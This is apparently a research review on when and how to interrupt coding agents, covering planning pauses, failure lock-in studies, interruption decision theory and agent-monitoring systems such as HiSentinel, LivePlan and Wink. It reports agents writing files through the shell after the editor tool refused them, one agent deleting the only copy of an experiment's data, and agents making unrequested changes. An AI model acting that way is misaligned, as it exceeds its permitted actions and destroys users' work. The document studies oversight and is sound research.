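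With GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner, the success rate rose from 50% to 65% in the SWE-agent harness, from 45% to 62% in OpenHands, and from 37% to 43% in Pi. When GPT-5.6 Sol instead reviewed the run periodically in SWE-agent, the success rate rose to 68%. That is not reliably better than PAUSE, and the reviews cost about nine times as much.

The benefit of a plan depended heavily on the planner's ability. Patel and colleagues restored 223 failed runs to a point shortly before the first edit and let them continue. With a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol, 79 succeeded, compared with 12 when the agent's own model wrote the plan and 9 with no plan.

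The runs resumed without a plan, with nothing else added, come close to measuring the effect of a pause by itself. Of the 223 failures, 9 became successes, and of the 178 successes, 10 became failures. Stopping and restarting had almost no net effect, at least in runs that the researchers could restore.

### Did the plan arrive before the first edit?

An agent can also change source files with a shell command, without using the editor tool. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that PAUSE doesn't detect this and that it sometimes happened in Pi, but they didn't measure how often. Varun (2026), in *Before the First Edit?*, investigated it using the runs they had published. The analysis separates five events:

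- Assignment: the run uses PAUSE.
- Configured trigger: the agent makes a request that the rule covers.
- Recorded trigger: the log shows that PAUSE stepped in.
- Delivered guidance: a plan appears in the conversation.
- Actual change: the contents of a source file differ after an action.

| Harness and test set | Runs | Recorded trigger | Plan delivered | No trigger, but an existing Python file changed |
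|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Python | 500 | 465 | 465 | 23 |
| SWE-agent, nine languages | 300 | 289 | 288 | 0 |
| Pi, Python | 500 | 261 | 260 | 136 |
| OpenHands, Python | 500 | 486 | 486 | 1 |

In Pi, the usual problem was a missing plan rather than a late one. PAUSE didn't step in during 239 of the 500 runs, and 136 of those still ended with a change to an existing Python file. In 128 of the 136, the editor tool had rejected a request to edit one of the changed files, nearly always because the request was in the wrong format. In 90 of those runs, the agent then ran a shell command that appears to write to the same file.

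The published runs don't include copies of the files at each step, so Varun looked for places where an agent read a file, ran one command, and then immediately repeated the same read. In seven runs, the text had changed between the two reads. The true number is probably much higher, since few agents happen to repeat a read exactly.

Late plans were harder to find. Among the 260 Pi runs that received a plan, Varun found one in which source code had demonstrably changed before the plan. Only 35 of those runs contained reads suitable for this comparison, so there may be others. The missing plans could help explain why PAUSE's gain was smallest in Pi, but the harnesses also differ in other ways.

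The rule also missed some ordinary edits. In 22 SWE-agent runs, the agent successfully used the editor tool on an existing Python file without triggering PAUSE. Nineteen of these runs involved pytest, a testing tool that keeps its code in src/_pytest. The list of source folders probably omitted that folder, though Varun couldn't confirm which list the researchers had used.

Varun also tested three rules on 39 prepared actions, 24 of which changed a source file.

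| When the harness provides guidance | Source changes preceded by guidance (of 24) | Other actions preceded by guidance (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Before editor requests | 3 | 6 |
| Before editor requests and shell commands containing certain text | 9 | 9 |
| Before every request | 24 | 15 |

Varun deliberately included difficult cases, so these results don't estimate how often each rule would work in practice, but they show that a command's text and exit code are poor evidence of whether it changed a file. One command altered a file and then reported failure, while another rewrote a file with identical contents. SI2CA, a separate system, identifies write commands by their text. In its published runs, the list of commands it looked for included "python -c" but not "python3 -c", and Varun found ten "python3 -c" commands that had apparently changed source files but weren't counted.

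In Varun's live runs with small Qwen2.5-Coder models, the agent made a plan before its first change in all 51 runs that changed Python code. But every first change used the editor tool, so these runs didn't test what happens when an agent uses the shell. They also don't show that planning improved the repairs.

A harness would have to hold every request to a tool that can write, or prevent writing until the plan arrives, to guarantee that the agent gets guidance before it changes anything. Agents also use the shell to read files, so holding every shell command would delay harmless ones. Varun recommends checking the files' contents before and after each action to confirm that the guarantee is met.

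### Which boundaries have agent experiments tested?

Patel and colleagues compared four places to pause, using failed runs that they restored and continued with a new plan from GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Where the run paused | Tasks solved (of 161) |
|---|---|
| After 20% of the actions | 43 |
| After the last explicit reasoning step before the first source edit | 56 |
| Immediately before the first source edit | 50 |
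| After 90% of the actions | 50 |

None of the other positions differed reliably from the one where agents solved 56 tasks. The live version of PAUSE steps in immediately before the edit. At the closest position in this test, agents solved 50 tasks, the same number as with a pause near the end. The experiment supports giving a struggling agent a good plan, but it doesn't support the first edit as the best time to do it. It also included only failed runs, so it can't show which position would disrupt a successful run least.

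There is less evidence about other boundaries. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues let models finish a paragraph, but those models had no tools. Zou and colleagues compared early messages with late ones but did not compare different kinds of boundaries.

The argument for waiting until the end of a test cycle, a plan stage or a commit is mainly an analogy with people, who are less annoyed by interruptions between tasks. The code is also more likely to work after a passing test run or at a commit, so the agent or the developer can change direction without first repairing a half-finished edit. Pausing before the first edit has a similar advantage, because there are no source changes to undo.

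## Should a correction wait for the next breakpoint?

A correction to a wrong assumption should usually reach the agent right away, while a correction about style can wait for a natural pause. Waiting may let the agent finish an edit or a test run, but it also gives the agent time to build more work on the mistake. Current harnesses already hold a steering message until the running action ends, so the choice is whether to hold it longer, for example until the next passing test run. The answer depends largely on how fast a mistake becomes hard to repair, which researchers have only begun to measure.

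### How soon does a failing run become unrecoverable?

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, traced how 1,184 failed runs went wrong. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, had produced the runs in three harnesses. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs with automatic tests. A language model drafted labels for each run, and two people then checked them against the full record and settled any disagreements. They marked three steps:

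- The decisive error is the error that, in hindsight, determined that the run would fail. It need not be the first error.
- Lock-in is the step after which the annotators saw no successful recovery.
- The first visible sign is the first output that reveals the problem, such as an error message.

The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12 and the median first visible sign at about step 16. Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps.

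The agent's median recovery window was only one step, although the difference between these two medians is about five. The difference between two medians can be far from the median of the differences, because the run in the middle of one ranking may be near the end of another. Three invented runs show how this happens.

| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Recovery window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 2 | Step 12 | 10 steps |
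| B | Step 7 | Step 7 | 0 steps |
| C | Step 20 | Step 21 | 1 step |
| Median | Step 7 | Step 12 | 1 step |

The real windows varied just as widely, so no single delay is safe for every mistake. The decisive error left no steps for recovery in 39% of the failed runs, one or two steps in 17%, and three or more in 44%. In 239 runs, the window was longer than ten steps.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository. At step 2, its command to find and enter the repository failed without printing an error. The agent assumed the command had worked and started building in the wrong directory. The annotators put lock-in at step 6. The first error message appeared at step 23, when git reported that the directory was not a repository. A developer who waited for an error message before stepping in would have been 17 steps late.

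But a developer can still correct the agent after lock-in, because lock-in describes what the agent did without help. Someone who noticed the wrong directory at step 10 could have told the agent to move the files, which would probably have saved the run with a few steps wasted.

### Which mistakes would a correction fix?

Zhao and colleagues attribute 58% of decisive errors to misused information. In these cases, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the error, or could easily have checked it, but ignored, forgot or misread something. The most common single cause was a false assumption about the task or the environment (31%), followed by missing knowledge (24%) and neglect of an explicit requirement (15%). In one run, the agent saw the message "sudo: not found", which meant only that a program was missing. It concluded that it lacked permission to create a shared directory and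 built the directory in the wrong place.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for teams of agents that mostly answered research questions. In 72% of 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model made these annotations without human review. A developer may be able to point out such evidence in one sentence, but missing knowledge is harder to supply in a short message.

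An error alone is not a reason to step in. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Agents in successful runs were also more likely to respond to a visible sign of error before it was too late (92%, compared with 37% in failed runs).

The 71% may make recovery look more common than it is, because it excludes failed runs. About 430 successful runs recovered from an error, while 1,184 runs did not recover from a decisive one, so about 27% of the runs with errors ended well. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found a similar rate of 30.5% after the first mistake. In 38.5% of runs, the agent never detected the mistake. Most of their runs also came from Terminal-Bench, so the two studies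 may overlap.

### Newer evidence from restarted runs

Hindsight labels depend on the annotator's judgment. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used an experiment instead in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restored a failed run at many steps, let the agent continue repeatedly from each, and counted how often it succeeded. The share of successes estimates the agent's chance of solving the task from that step. The main agent used the newer model Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers measured 47 of its failed runs, with about 331 continuations per run.

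Shen and colleagues define the point of no return as the step from which they could be confident that the chance of success was below 15%. It came a median of 6 steps after the largest drop in that chance. In 17 runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, the chance of success fell over several steps, so a correction did not become urgent at any one moment.

Six steps is much longer than one, but the studies differ in their tasks, models and definitions. Shen and colleagues studied only tasks that the agent sometimes solved, and recovery may be easier on those.

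Their results also cast some doubt on hindsight labels. They asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, and at 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success hadn't fallen. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested. Zhao and colleagues had two people check every label and asked a different question, so their labels may be more accurate. Nobody has tested those labels this way.

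Both studies measured agents that received no help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the harm from a late correction. The researchers removed a piece of information from each task description and supplied it partway through the run. They set the timing as a percentage of the number of actions usually taken with complete instructions. The table shows the combined results for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on coding tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

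| Missing information | Supplied at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| A rule or limit | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| An input, such as a data source | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the coding tasks, late information helped less than early information but was still much better than none. These results contradict the warning in the study's summary that supplying information after the midpoint is worse than never supplying it. Delay did more harm in short tasks that involved calling a few tools. Success in those tasks fell from 78% to 50% when the goal arrived 30% of the way through instead of 10%, and by 70% the information no longer helped.

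Each row of the table covers only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model, so the small differences are unreliable. In the coding tasks, delaying the message also raised the average number of wasted actions before it arrived, from 0.7 at the earliest point to 10.4 at the latest.

### When is a suspicion strong enough to act on?

A developer who suspects a mistake has to decide first whether to interrupt the agent at all, and then when. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) derived a rule for a similar decision from work on LookOut, a program that read the user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then open the calendar, which would help the user if it had guessed correctly and annoy them otherwise.

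There are four possible outcomes, each with a utility, which is a number for how good the outcome is.

| | The user has the goal (G) | The user doesn't have the goal (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| The program acts (A) | u(A, G) | u(A, ¬G) |
| The program doesn't act (¬A) | u(¬A, G) | u(¬A, ¬G) |

If p is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are

EU(act) = p·u(A, G) + (1 − p)·u(A, ¬G)

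EU(don't act) = p·u(¬A, G) + (1 − p)·u(¬A, ¬G)

The program should act when the first is greater than the second. At the threshold probability p* they are equal, which rearranges to

p*·[u(A, G) − u(¬A, G)] = (1 − p*)·[u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit of acting when the user wants help, B. The bracket on the right is the cost of acting when the user doesn't, C. So

p* = C / (B + C)

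For a coding agent, G can stand for "the agent has made a mistake that needs correcting". Suppose that correcting a real mistake saves 20 minutes, while a mistaken correction wastes 10 because the agent abandons a good approach. The threshold is then 10 / (20 + 10), or one third, so a developer who is 50% sure the agent has made such a mistake should step in.

The threshold changes with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, which lowers it.

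Horvitz also considers asking the user first. Asking does less harm than acting wrongly, but it is slower than acting correctly without asking. In the example, suppose the developer can ask "Are you sure you're inside the repository?" and this takes one minute. Asking then saves 19 minutes if there is a mistake and loses one if there isn't. This replaces the single threshold with two, so the developer should do nothing if the chance of a mistake is below 5%, ask if it is between 5% and 90%, and correct the agent without asking if it is above 90%.

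### Waiting up to a deadline

LookOut also timed its offers of help, waiting longer on long emails because users spent more time on them before turning to their calendars. Bounded deferral is a more general way to choose the moment. It holds a message until the person is free or a maximum wait runs out.

Achloptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out how long the maximum wait should be. In the simplest version, a busy person is equally likely to become free at any moment. Waiting a little longer then reduces the expected cost as long as

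f′(t) < λc

- f′(t) is the cost of each additional second of delay after the message has waited t seconds.
- λ is the chance per second that the person becomes free.
- c is the cost of interrupting the person while they are busy.

Suppose an interruption would take 60 seconds of a developer's time, and the chance of a free moment is 2% per second. Waiting one more second then saves the developer 1.2 seconds on average, so the message should wait if a second of delay does less harm than losing that time. If the harm per second always stays below this level, the best policy is to wait until the developer is free, however long it takes. If it is always above, the message should arrive at once. Waiting until a deadline and then interrupting is best only if delay does little harm at first and much more later, as with a reminder about a meeting.

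The wait for a breakpoint can be short. Horvitz and colleagues analysed the activity of 113 people at Microsoft and found that their busy periods lasted 43 seconds on average. They also used two employees' logs to estimate the effect of holding email alerts for up to four minutes when the employee was busy. Over a working week, the number of alerts shown during busy periods would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to none for the other.

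A correction goes the other way, from the person to the agent. An agent has no concentration to protect, so c is the time saved by interrupting at a breakpoint, which might include time the agent would otherwise spend repairing a half-finished edit.

### A rule for corrections, as an illustration

The following rule applies these ideas to a coding agent. It is an illustration that nobody has tested. It assumes that the developer has already decided to send a correction, which can arrive now or at the next breakpoint, k steps later. The expected cost of waiting is about

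p·[1 − (1 − h)^k]·L + p·k·w

- p is the probability that the error is real.
- h is the chance of lock-in at each step if the error is real.
- k is the number of steps to the next breakpoint.
- L is the time lost if the run locks in.
- w is the time that each step wastes if the error is real.

The chance that the run avoids lock-in is 1 − h for one step and (1 − h)^k for k steps in a row. The term in square brackets is therefore the chance that the run locks in before the breakpoint. The correction should wait if the total is less than the time a cleaner interruption saves.

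In the first invented case, the developer is 80% sure that the agent is writing code for the wrong database, because a colleague may have changed the database recently. A passing test run is probably three steps away. In the second, the developer is 80% sure that the agent's variable name breaks the project's conventions. Renaming it later would take a minute, and the code works under either name, so the steps taken before then are not wasted.

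| | Wrong database | Variable name |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the error is real (p) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of lock-in per step (h) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Steps to the breakpoint (k) | 3 | 3 |
| Loss after lock-in (L) | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| Waste per step (w) | 10 seconds | None |
| Expected loss from lock-in | 4.3 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| Expected waste | 0.4 minutes | None |
| Saving from a cleaner interruption | 1 minute | 1 minute |
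| Better choice | Correct now | Wait |

For the database, the chance of lock-in within three steps is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Multiplying this by 0.8 and 20 minutes gives an expected loss of 4.3 minutes. Waiting even one step would lose more than the minute it might save. For the variable name, the expected loss from waiting can't exceed 0.8 minutes, so the correction could wait until the end of the task.

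Often nobody knows how far away the next breakpoint is. The developer or the harness can then apply the condition from bounded deferral one step at a time. If one step in three ends at a breakpoint, waiting for another step has a one-in-three chance of saving a minute, an expected saving of 20 seconds. Waiting for that step loses about 1.7 minutes in the database case and about 5 seconds in the variable case.

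The result for the database depends heavily on h, and 0.1 may be too high, since a correction can still work after the agent could no longer recover without help. In the coding tasks that Gulati and colleagues tested, providing the information at the 30% point instead of the 10% point removed between an eighth and just over a quarter of its benefit. In a 60-step run, that delay is 12 steps, so each step of delay removes about 1% to 3% of the benefit. With h at 0.02, the expected loss from lock-in falls to 0.9 minutes. Including the wasted steps, the expected loss from waiting is about 1.3 minutes, so correcting now is still better, but only by about 20 seconds.

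The one-minute saving is also a guess. Patel and colleagues compared four places to pause in failing runs and found no reliable advantage for the most successful one, so the true saving may be smaller. That would strengthen the case for correcting the agent now.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The rule treats the coming steps as equally dangerous, which is wrong if one action would do most of the damage. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost, yet the run still counted as solved.

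Suppose a developer sees such a deletion coming and thinks there is only a 1 in 50 chance that the directory is irreplaceable. If replacing the data would take two weeks of computing, the expected loss is almost seven hours. Checking takes a minute, so no plausible saving from waiting for a breakpoint could justify letting the command run first.

A steering message can't be relied on to stop the command here, because it may not reach the model until the command has finished. The harness has to hold the command before it runs, or the developer has to deny it. If the command is already running, a hard stop may limit the damage, although stopping something like a database migration halfway can also cause damage.

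Returning to a checkpoint may not undo what an agent did before it was corrected. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company was trying to contact a colleague and gave the administrator account it was using that colleague's name. Restoring the agent's own state would not have changed the account name back.

A harness could hold a less urgent correction until the next breakpoint or until the agent proposes an irreversible action, whichever comes first.

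### What the rule leaves out

#### Unknown probabilities

The developer has to guess p and h, and software has not estimated them well. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a monitor could recognize lock-in as it happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given only the beginnings of 600 runs, half of which later succeeded. Its reports of lock-in were correct 82% of the time, but it caught only 28.8% of cases, and its median warning time was zero steps. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

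The monitor did worse without the task's requirements, catching only 18.2% of cases. The requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising the share caught from 3% to 22%. A developer knows what they asked for, and often knows things they never wrote down, so they may recognize errors that a monitor would miss.

Estimating the danger from an agent's general behavior is harder still. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 coding runs and tried to predict which would fail from the first 20,000 tokens of each. The predictors included counts of the agent's actions and a small language model trained for the purpose. Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, the predictors identified the successful one about half the time, no better than chance. A vague feeling early on that a run is going badly is therefore weak evidence,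 much weaker than a specific fact the developer can check, such as the agent being in the wrong directory.

#### Errors the agent would fix anyway

Waiting also gives the agent a chance to fix the error itself, so the developer may not need to interrupt. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors by agents that used desktop programs and websites. The agents fixed 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. The rate ranged from 46% to 66% across three models on desktop tasks and was 33% for a different model on web tasks. These rates are higher than the recovery rates for whole runs, partly because they count errors fixed rather than tasks completed.

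If the agent had a 50% chance of fixing the wrong-database mistake before it did any harm, the expected time lost by waiting in the example would fall from 4.7 minutes to about 2.4. That is still more than a minute, so the correction should go out now.

The likely source of feedback matters more than the average rate. Rahman and colleagues found that software engineering agents often recovered from errors they hadn't noticed in their own reasoning, because the environment gave them detailed feedback. A developer can reasonably leave a typing error for the next test run to expose, but an agent working in the wrong directory may get no such feedback until the end.

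#### The cost of watching

The rule applies only after someone notices an error, and noticing takes time. If each step takes ten seconds, the six steps that Shen and colleagues measured last one minute, and a developer who checks the agent every five minutes will usually miss them. Developers also can't rely on the agent to report its own mistakes. *SecondChance* (2026) reports that in simulated customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol told the user about an error in 74% of runs when it had no recovery plan to follow, but no other model did so in more than 6%.

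Watching the whole run can easily take more time than it saves. Suppose a run lasts ten minutes, and an early correction would save 20 minutes in one run out of five. Watching then takes ten minutes per run and saves four on average. Checking only the beginning takes less time, and many of the important errors happen there. The median decisive error in Zhao and colleagues' data came at step 7, and in 35 of the 47 runs that Shen and colleagues measured, the largest drop in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first edit. A developer with two minutes to spare would probably do best to check the agent's assumptions before it starts changing code.

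## Can a monitoring model decide when to step in?

A monitoring model can help a coding agent solve more tasks, at least if the agent often fails on its own. In one test, a small monitor raised an agent's success rate from 30% to 44%. It is less clear that monitors help by choosing the right moment, because experiments that varied the timing of messages usually changed their number or content as well. Some monitors also caused more failures than they prevented.

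### Predicting failure is not enough

Suppose an agent proposes an edit, and a monitor has to decide whether the harness should run it. The monitor has the task, the run so far and the edit. But the right decision depends on what would happen with and without an intervention, and even the record of a finished run shows only one of these outcomes.

A monitor can be good at predicting failure and still do harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict whether an agent's run would fail, mostly on question-answering tasks. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the first as riskier about 94% of the time. The researchers then let it undo an agent's last action whenever it predicted failure. On one set of questions, the MiniMax-M2.1 agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38%, while GLM-4.7's stayed at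 70%.

They express the effect of a monitor on the success rate as

change = p·r − (1 − p)·d

- p is the share of tasks that the agent fails without the monitor.
- r is the share of those failures that the monitor turns into successes.
- d is the share of the agent's successes that the monitor turns into failures.

The change is positive when p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot with simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the monitor could help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent in the pilot failed 89% of the time, and the monitor helped slightly.

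### How HiSentinel learns from finished runs

HiSentinel tries to learn when an intervention is worthwhile, rather than just when something is wrong. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, describe the system. (They are not the team that wrote *Failure as a Process*, despite the matching surnames.) Before the harness runs an action, the monitor chooses one of three responses:

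- Allow: the harness runs the action.
- Redirect: the harness holds the action back, and the agent receives advice and proposes another.
- Pause: the agent stops until a person supplies missing information, permission or a preference.

To build the training data, SWE-Intervene, the researchers took 6,923 decision points from recorded coding runs. GPT-5.5 labelled most of them after reading the task, the run so far, the proposed action and what happened afterward. It had to judge whether stepping in would have made the agent more likely to finish the task. If the agent was already correcting its mistake, the right label was "allow". Human reviewers then checked 2,252 proposed interventions and rejected 570, often because the error was minor or the agent had already noticed it.

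Natural examples of "pause" were scarce, so the researchers added moments from SWE-chat just before an agent asked its user a question. They removed the question and the answer, so the monitor had to infer from the earlier text that the agent needed help.

Training uses two models. The teacher, with 30 billion parameters, receives the recorded future as well as the past and predicts only "allow" or "intervene". The student, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, receives only what a monitor would have at the time. It is trained partly on the labels and partly to match the teacher's probabilities. The teacher's training data excludes the added SWE-chat questions, because in those runs the recorded future already contains the person's answer.

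A gate decides which of the teacher's predictions the student should imitate. It admits a prediction if the teacher, when given the future, predicts the correct label and gives it a higher probability than it does without the future. For example, if the correct label is "intervene" and the teacher gives it a probability of 55% without the future and 85% with it, the gate admits the prediction. If the probability had fallen to 52%, the prediction would still have been correct, but the gate would have excluded it because the future didn't help.

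The student's training minimizes

L = L_route + λ · E[m · τ² · D(teacher ‖ student)]

- L_route is the penalty for giving the correct label (allow, redirect or pause) a low probability.
- λ sets how much imitation of the teacher counts, up to 0.25.
- E is the average over examples with a usable recorded future.
- m is 1 if the gate admits the example and 0 if it doesn't.
- D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. For this comparison, the student's probabilities for "redirect" and "pause" are added together to give "intervene".
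- τ, set to 2, softens both sets of probabilities so that the student also learns how confident the teacher was. Multiplying by τ² keeps this part of the loss from shrinking as a result.

The researchers train the model's advice separately from its decisions. They freeze the part of the model that makes the decision, teach the rest to imitate good advice, and then train it on pairs of better and worse advice. About 77% of the resulting advice was grounded in the evidence, compared with 67% when they trained decisions and advice together.

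In one run, an agent had to stop the documentation tool Sphinx from warning about certain missing files. It proposed an edit with an empty branch, which would have let the program continue to the warning. HiSentinel held back the edit and asked for a more focused correction. The agent then moved the check earlier in the code, and the tests passed.

### Did HiSentinel's interventions help?

The main test used SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 bug reports. Another used 100 tasks from Ask or Assume, which hides an important detail from the agent. The table gives results for the larger student.

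| Agent | Bug reports solved, alone | With HiSentinel | Tokens per run, alone | With HiSentinel | Tasks with hidden details solved, alone | With HiSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 44% | 0.29 million | 0.43 million | 23% | 33% |
| Devstral | 20% | 30% | 1.16 million | 1.34 million | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 0.26 million | 0.41 million | 58% | 61% |

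On the tasks with hidden details, a pause let the agent question a simulated user who had the full description, so some of that gain came from new information.

With Qwen3-Coder, HiSentinel intervened 242 times on the 50 bug reports, nearly five times per task. The researchers rated 109 of the interventions beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. Their ratings didn't depend on what happened next, so "beneficial" means that the intervention looked sensible at the time. Eight tasks that failed without the monitor succeeded with it, and one did the reverse, raising the number solved from 15 to 22. If the monitor had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the monitor raised the number of bug reports solved by only three, which could easily be chance.

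In Vasudev and colleagues' terms, HiSentinel rescued 8 of Qwen3-Coder's 35 failures and lost 1 of its 15 successes. At those rates, it would help any agent that fails more than about 23% of the time, but it would lower the success rate of an agent that fails only 10% of the time by nearly 4 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single lost run, and a stronger agent may cope better with bad advice. Still, it shows why a monitor that helps a weak agent could be useless or harmful for a strong one.

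The 50-task test is also sensitive to small changes. The researchers tried to save computation by storing intermediate results between checks. This shouldn't have affected the monitor's decisions, but 13 of 896 decisions changed even though the text was identical, and the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18. A version of HiSentinel whose teacher never received the recorded future also solved 18, so this test can't establish that the recorded future made the monitor better.

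Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are hindsight judgments and not measured differences between outcomes. GPT-5.5 and the reviewers knew what happened after an action, but nobody ran the alternative. Shen and colleagues' experiment with restarted runs is a reason to doubt such labels. On a separate set of failed runs, the larger student identified the exact step of the decisive error in only about 10% of cases.

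### Checking every few steps

A simpler monitor reviews the run at fixed intervals. SWE-PRM (2025) does this every five steps. Its prompt lists 12 kinds of error, including repeating a step, misunderstanding the problem, inventing a tool's output and failing to check the work. For each error it finds, the monitor gives evidence and a way to recover.

*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adapted this prompt and trained small models to give brief strategic advice every 5 or 10 steps. Each monitored run began with the same opening steps as the unmonitored run, which removed one source of random variation. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the best trained monitor raised the success rates of six agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. These figures are slightly high because the paper reports results from whichever interval worked better for each combination of agent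 and monitor.

Some of the improvement may have come from getting agents to finish. GLM-4.7-Flash, which gained the most, submitted a solution in 36% of runs on its own and in 83% with the monitor. The monitor is instructed to prioritize submission after step 100 of a possible 150.

A released *Steer, Don't Solve* monitor did much worse when Zhao and colleagues tested it on their 50 bug reports. Qwen3-Coder's success rate fell from 30% to 28%, and Devstral's rose from 20% to 24%. These changes amount to only one or two tasks, so they are compatible with almost any modest effect. Zhao and colleagues also used different agents and stopped them after 100 steps, so the reminders to submit would never have appeared unless they adjusted the setting.

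The results for SWE-PRM differ even more. When Zhao and colleagues ran it with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen3-Coder's success rate fell from 30% to 20%. They rated three of SWE-PRM's 284 interventions beneficial. It rescued one run and made six others fail. But when Gandhi and colleagues gave SWE-PRM's original prompt to Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 9% to 41%. Opus is a far stronger model than Qwen3-32B, and the agents often copied its suggested code, so Opus was partly solving the tasks itself. The interval was probably not the main reason for the improvement.

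### Waiting for a sign of trouble

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, which uses fixed rules to decide when to step in. The rules check for signs of a problem, such as repeated actions, seven consecutive steps in the same phase of work, or an attempt to submit code without testing it. LivePlan requests advice from a stronger model only when a rule detects a problem. The researchers compared it with a version that requested advice from the same model every five steps.

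| Agent | Success alone | Advice every five steps | Advice after a sign of trouble | Successes lost with advice every five steps | Successes lost with LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% | 16 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% | 11 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% | 17 | 7 |

Both versions rescued about the same number of failing runs. LivePlan did better mainly because it caused fewer otherwise successful runs to fail, which suggests that unnecessary advice does harm. It also gave advice less often. With MiniMax, for example, it gave advice 1.5 times per run, compared with 7.4 for the other version.

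Some of the lost runs would have failed anyway, since agents don't solve the same tasks every time. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on tasks that had the same outcome in two unmonitored runs. LivePlan's advantage over regular advice shrank from 2–5 percentage points to 0.5–3. LivePlan also gave its adviser the type of problem the rules had found and could block some actions, so timing was not the only difference.

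In one of the failures with regular advice, a badly timed message did harm. At step 10, the agent, DeepSeek-V3, had just opened the code that contained the bug. The adviser wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found it and recommended more searching, so the agent searched for another five steps. After step 15 the adviser suggested a repair, but by then the agent had decided to submit.

Rules also miss some failures. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran LivePlan on 300 tasks. Of these, 152 failed, and the rules had detected nothing in 35 of the failures. In those cases, the agents had typically repaired the wrong code, or repaired the right code incorrectly, without any unusual pattern of actions.

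### Wink, a monitor in daily use

Meta has tested a monitor on its own developers' work. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) read runs that developers had marked "Dislike" and identified the main kinds of misbehavior. They then used a language model to look for the same problems in about 43,000 runs from five weeks of ordinary use.

| Misbehavior | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 16.0% |
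| Failing repeatedly to use a tool correctly | 14.0% |
| Making changes nobody asked for | 6.6% |
| Getting stuck in a loop | 5.2% |
| Any of these | 29.2% |

Wink checks for these problems at fixed intervals while the agent keeps working. If it finds one, it adds a correction, which the developer doesn't see, to the conversation.

A language model judged whether the agent had recovered, meaning that the misbehavior stopped and the agent made progress over the next 15 steps. The recovery rate was 91% in 5,194 runs with one correction and 79% in 5,360 runs with several. These rates probably overstate Wink's effect. If misbehavior continued after the first correction, Wink would often send another, which put the run in the group with several corrections. The evaluation also did not compare these runs with uncorrected ones, and Duan and colleagues found that agents fix many errors without help.

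Two other experiments included a comparison. In one, Wink checked every five steps but sent corrections in only some runs. It found misbehavior in 18.6% of checks in the runs without corrections and 15.1% in the runs with them.

The other was a 15-day live trial with Wink on for half of the traffic. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session, and sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens. The trial didn't report whether the resulting code was better. It is still the best evidence that a monitor can slightly reduce the work of supervising an agent. The effect is much smaller than a 91% recovery rate might suggest, partly because most sessions probably needed no correction.

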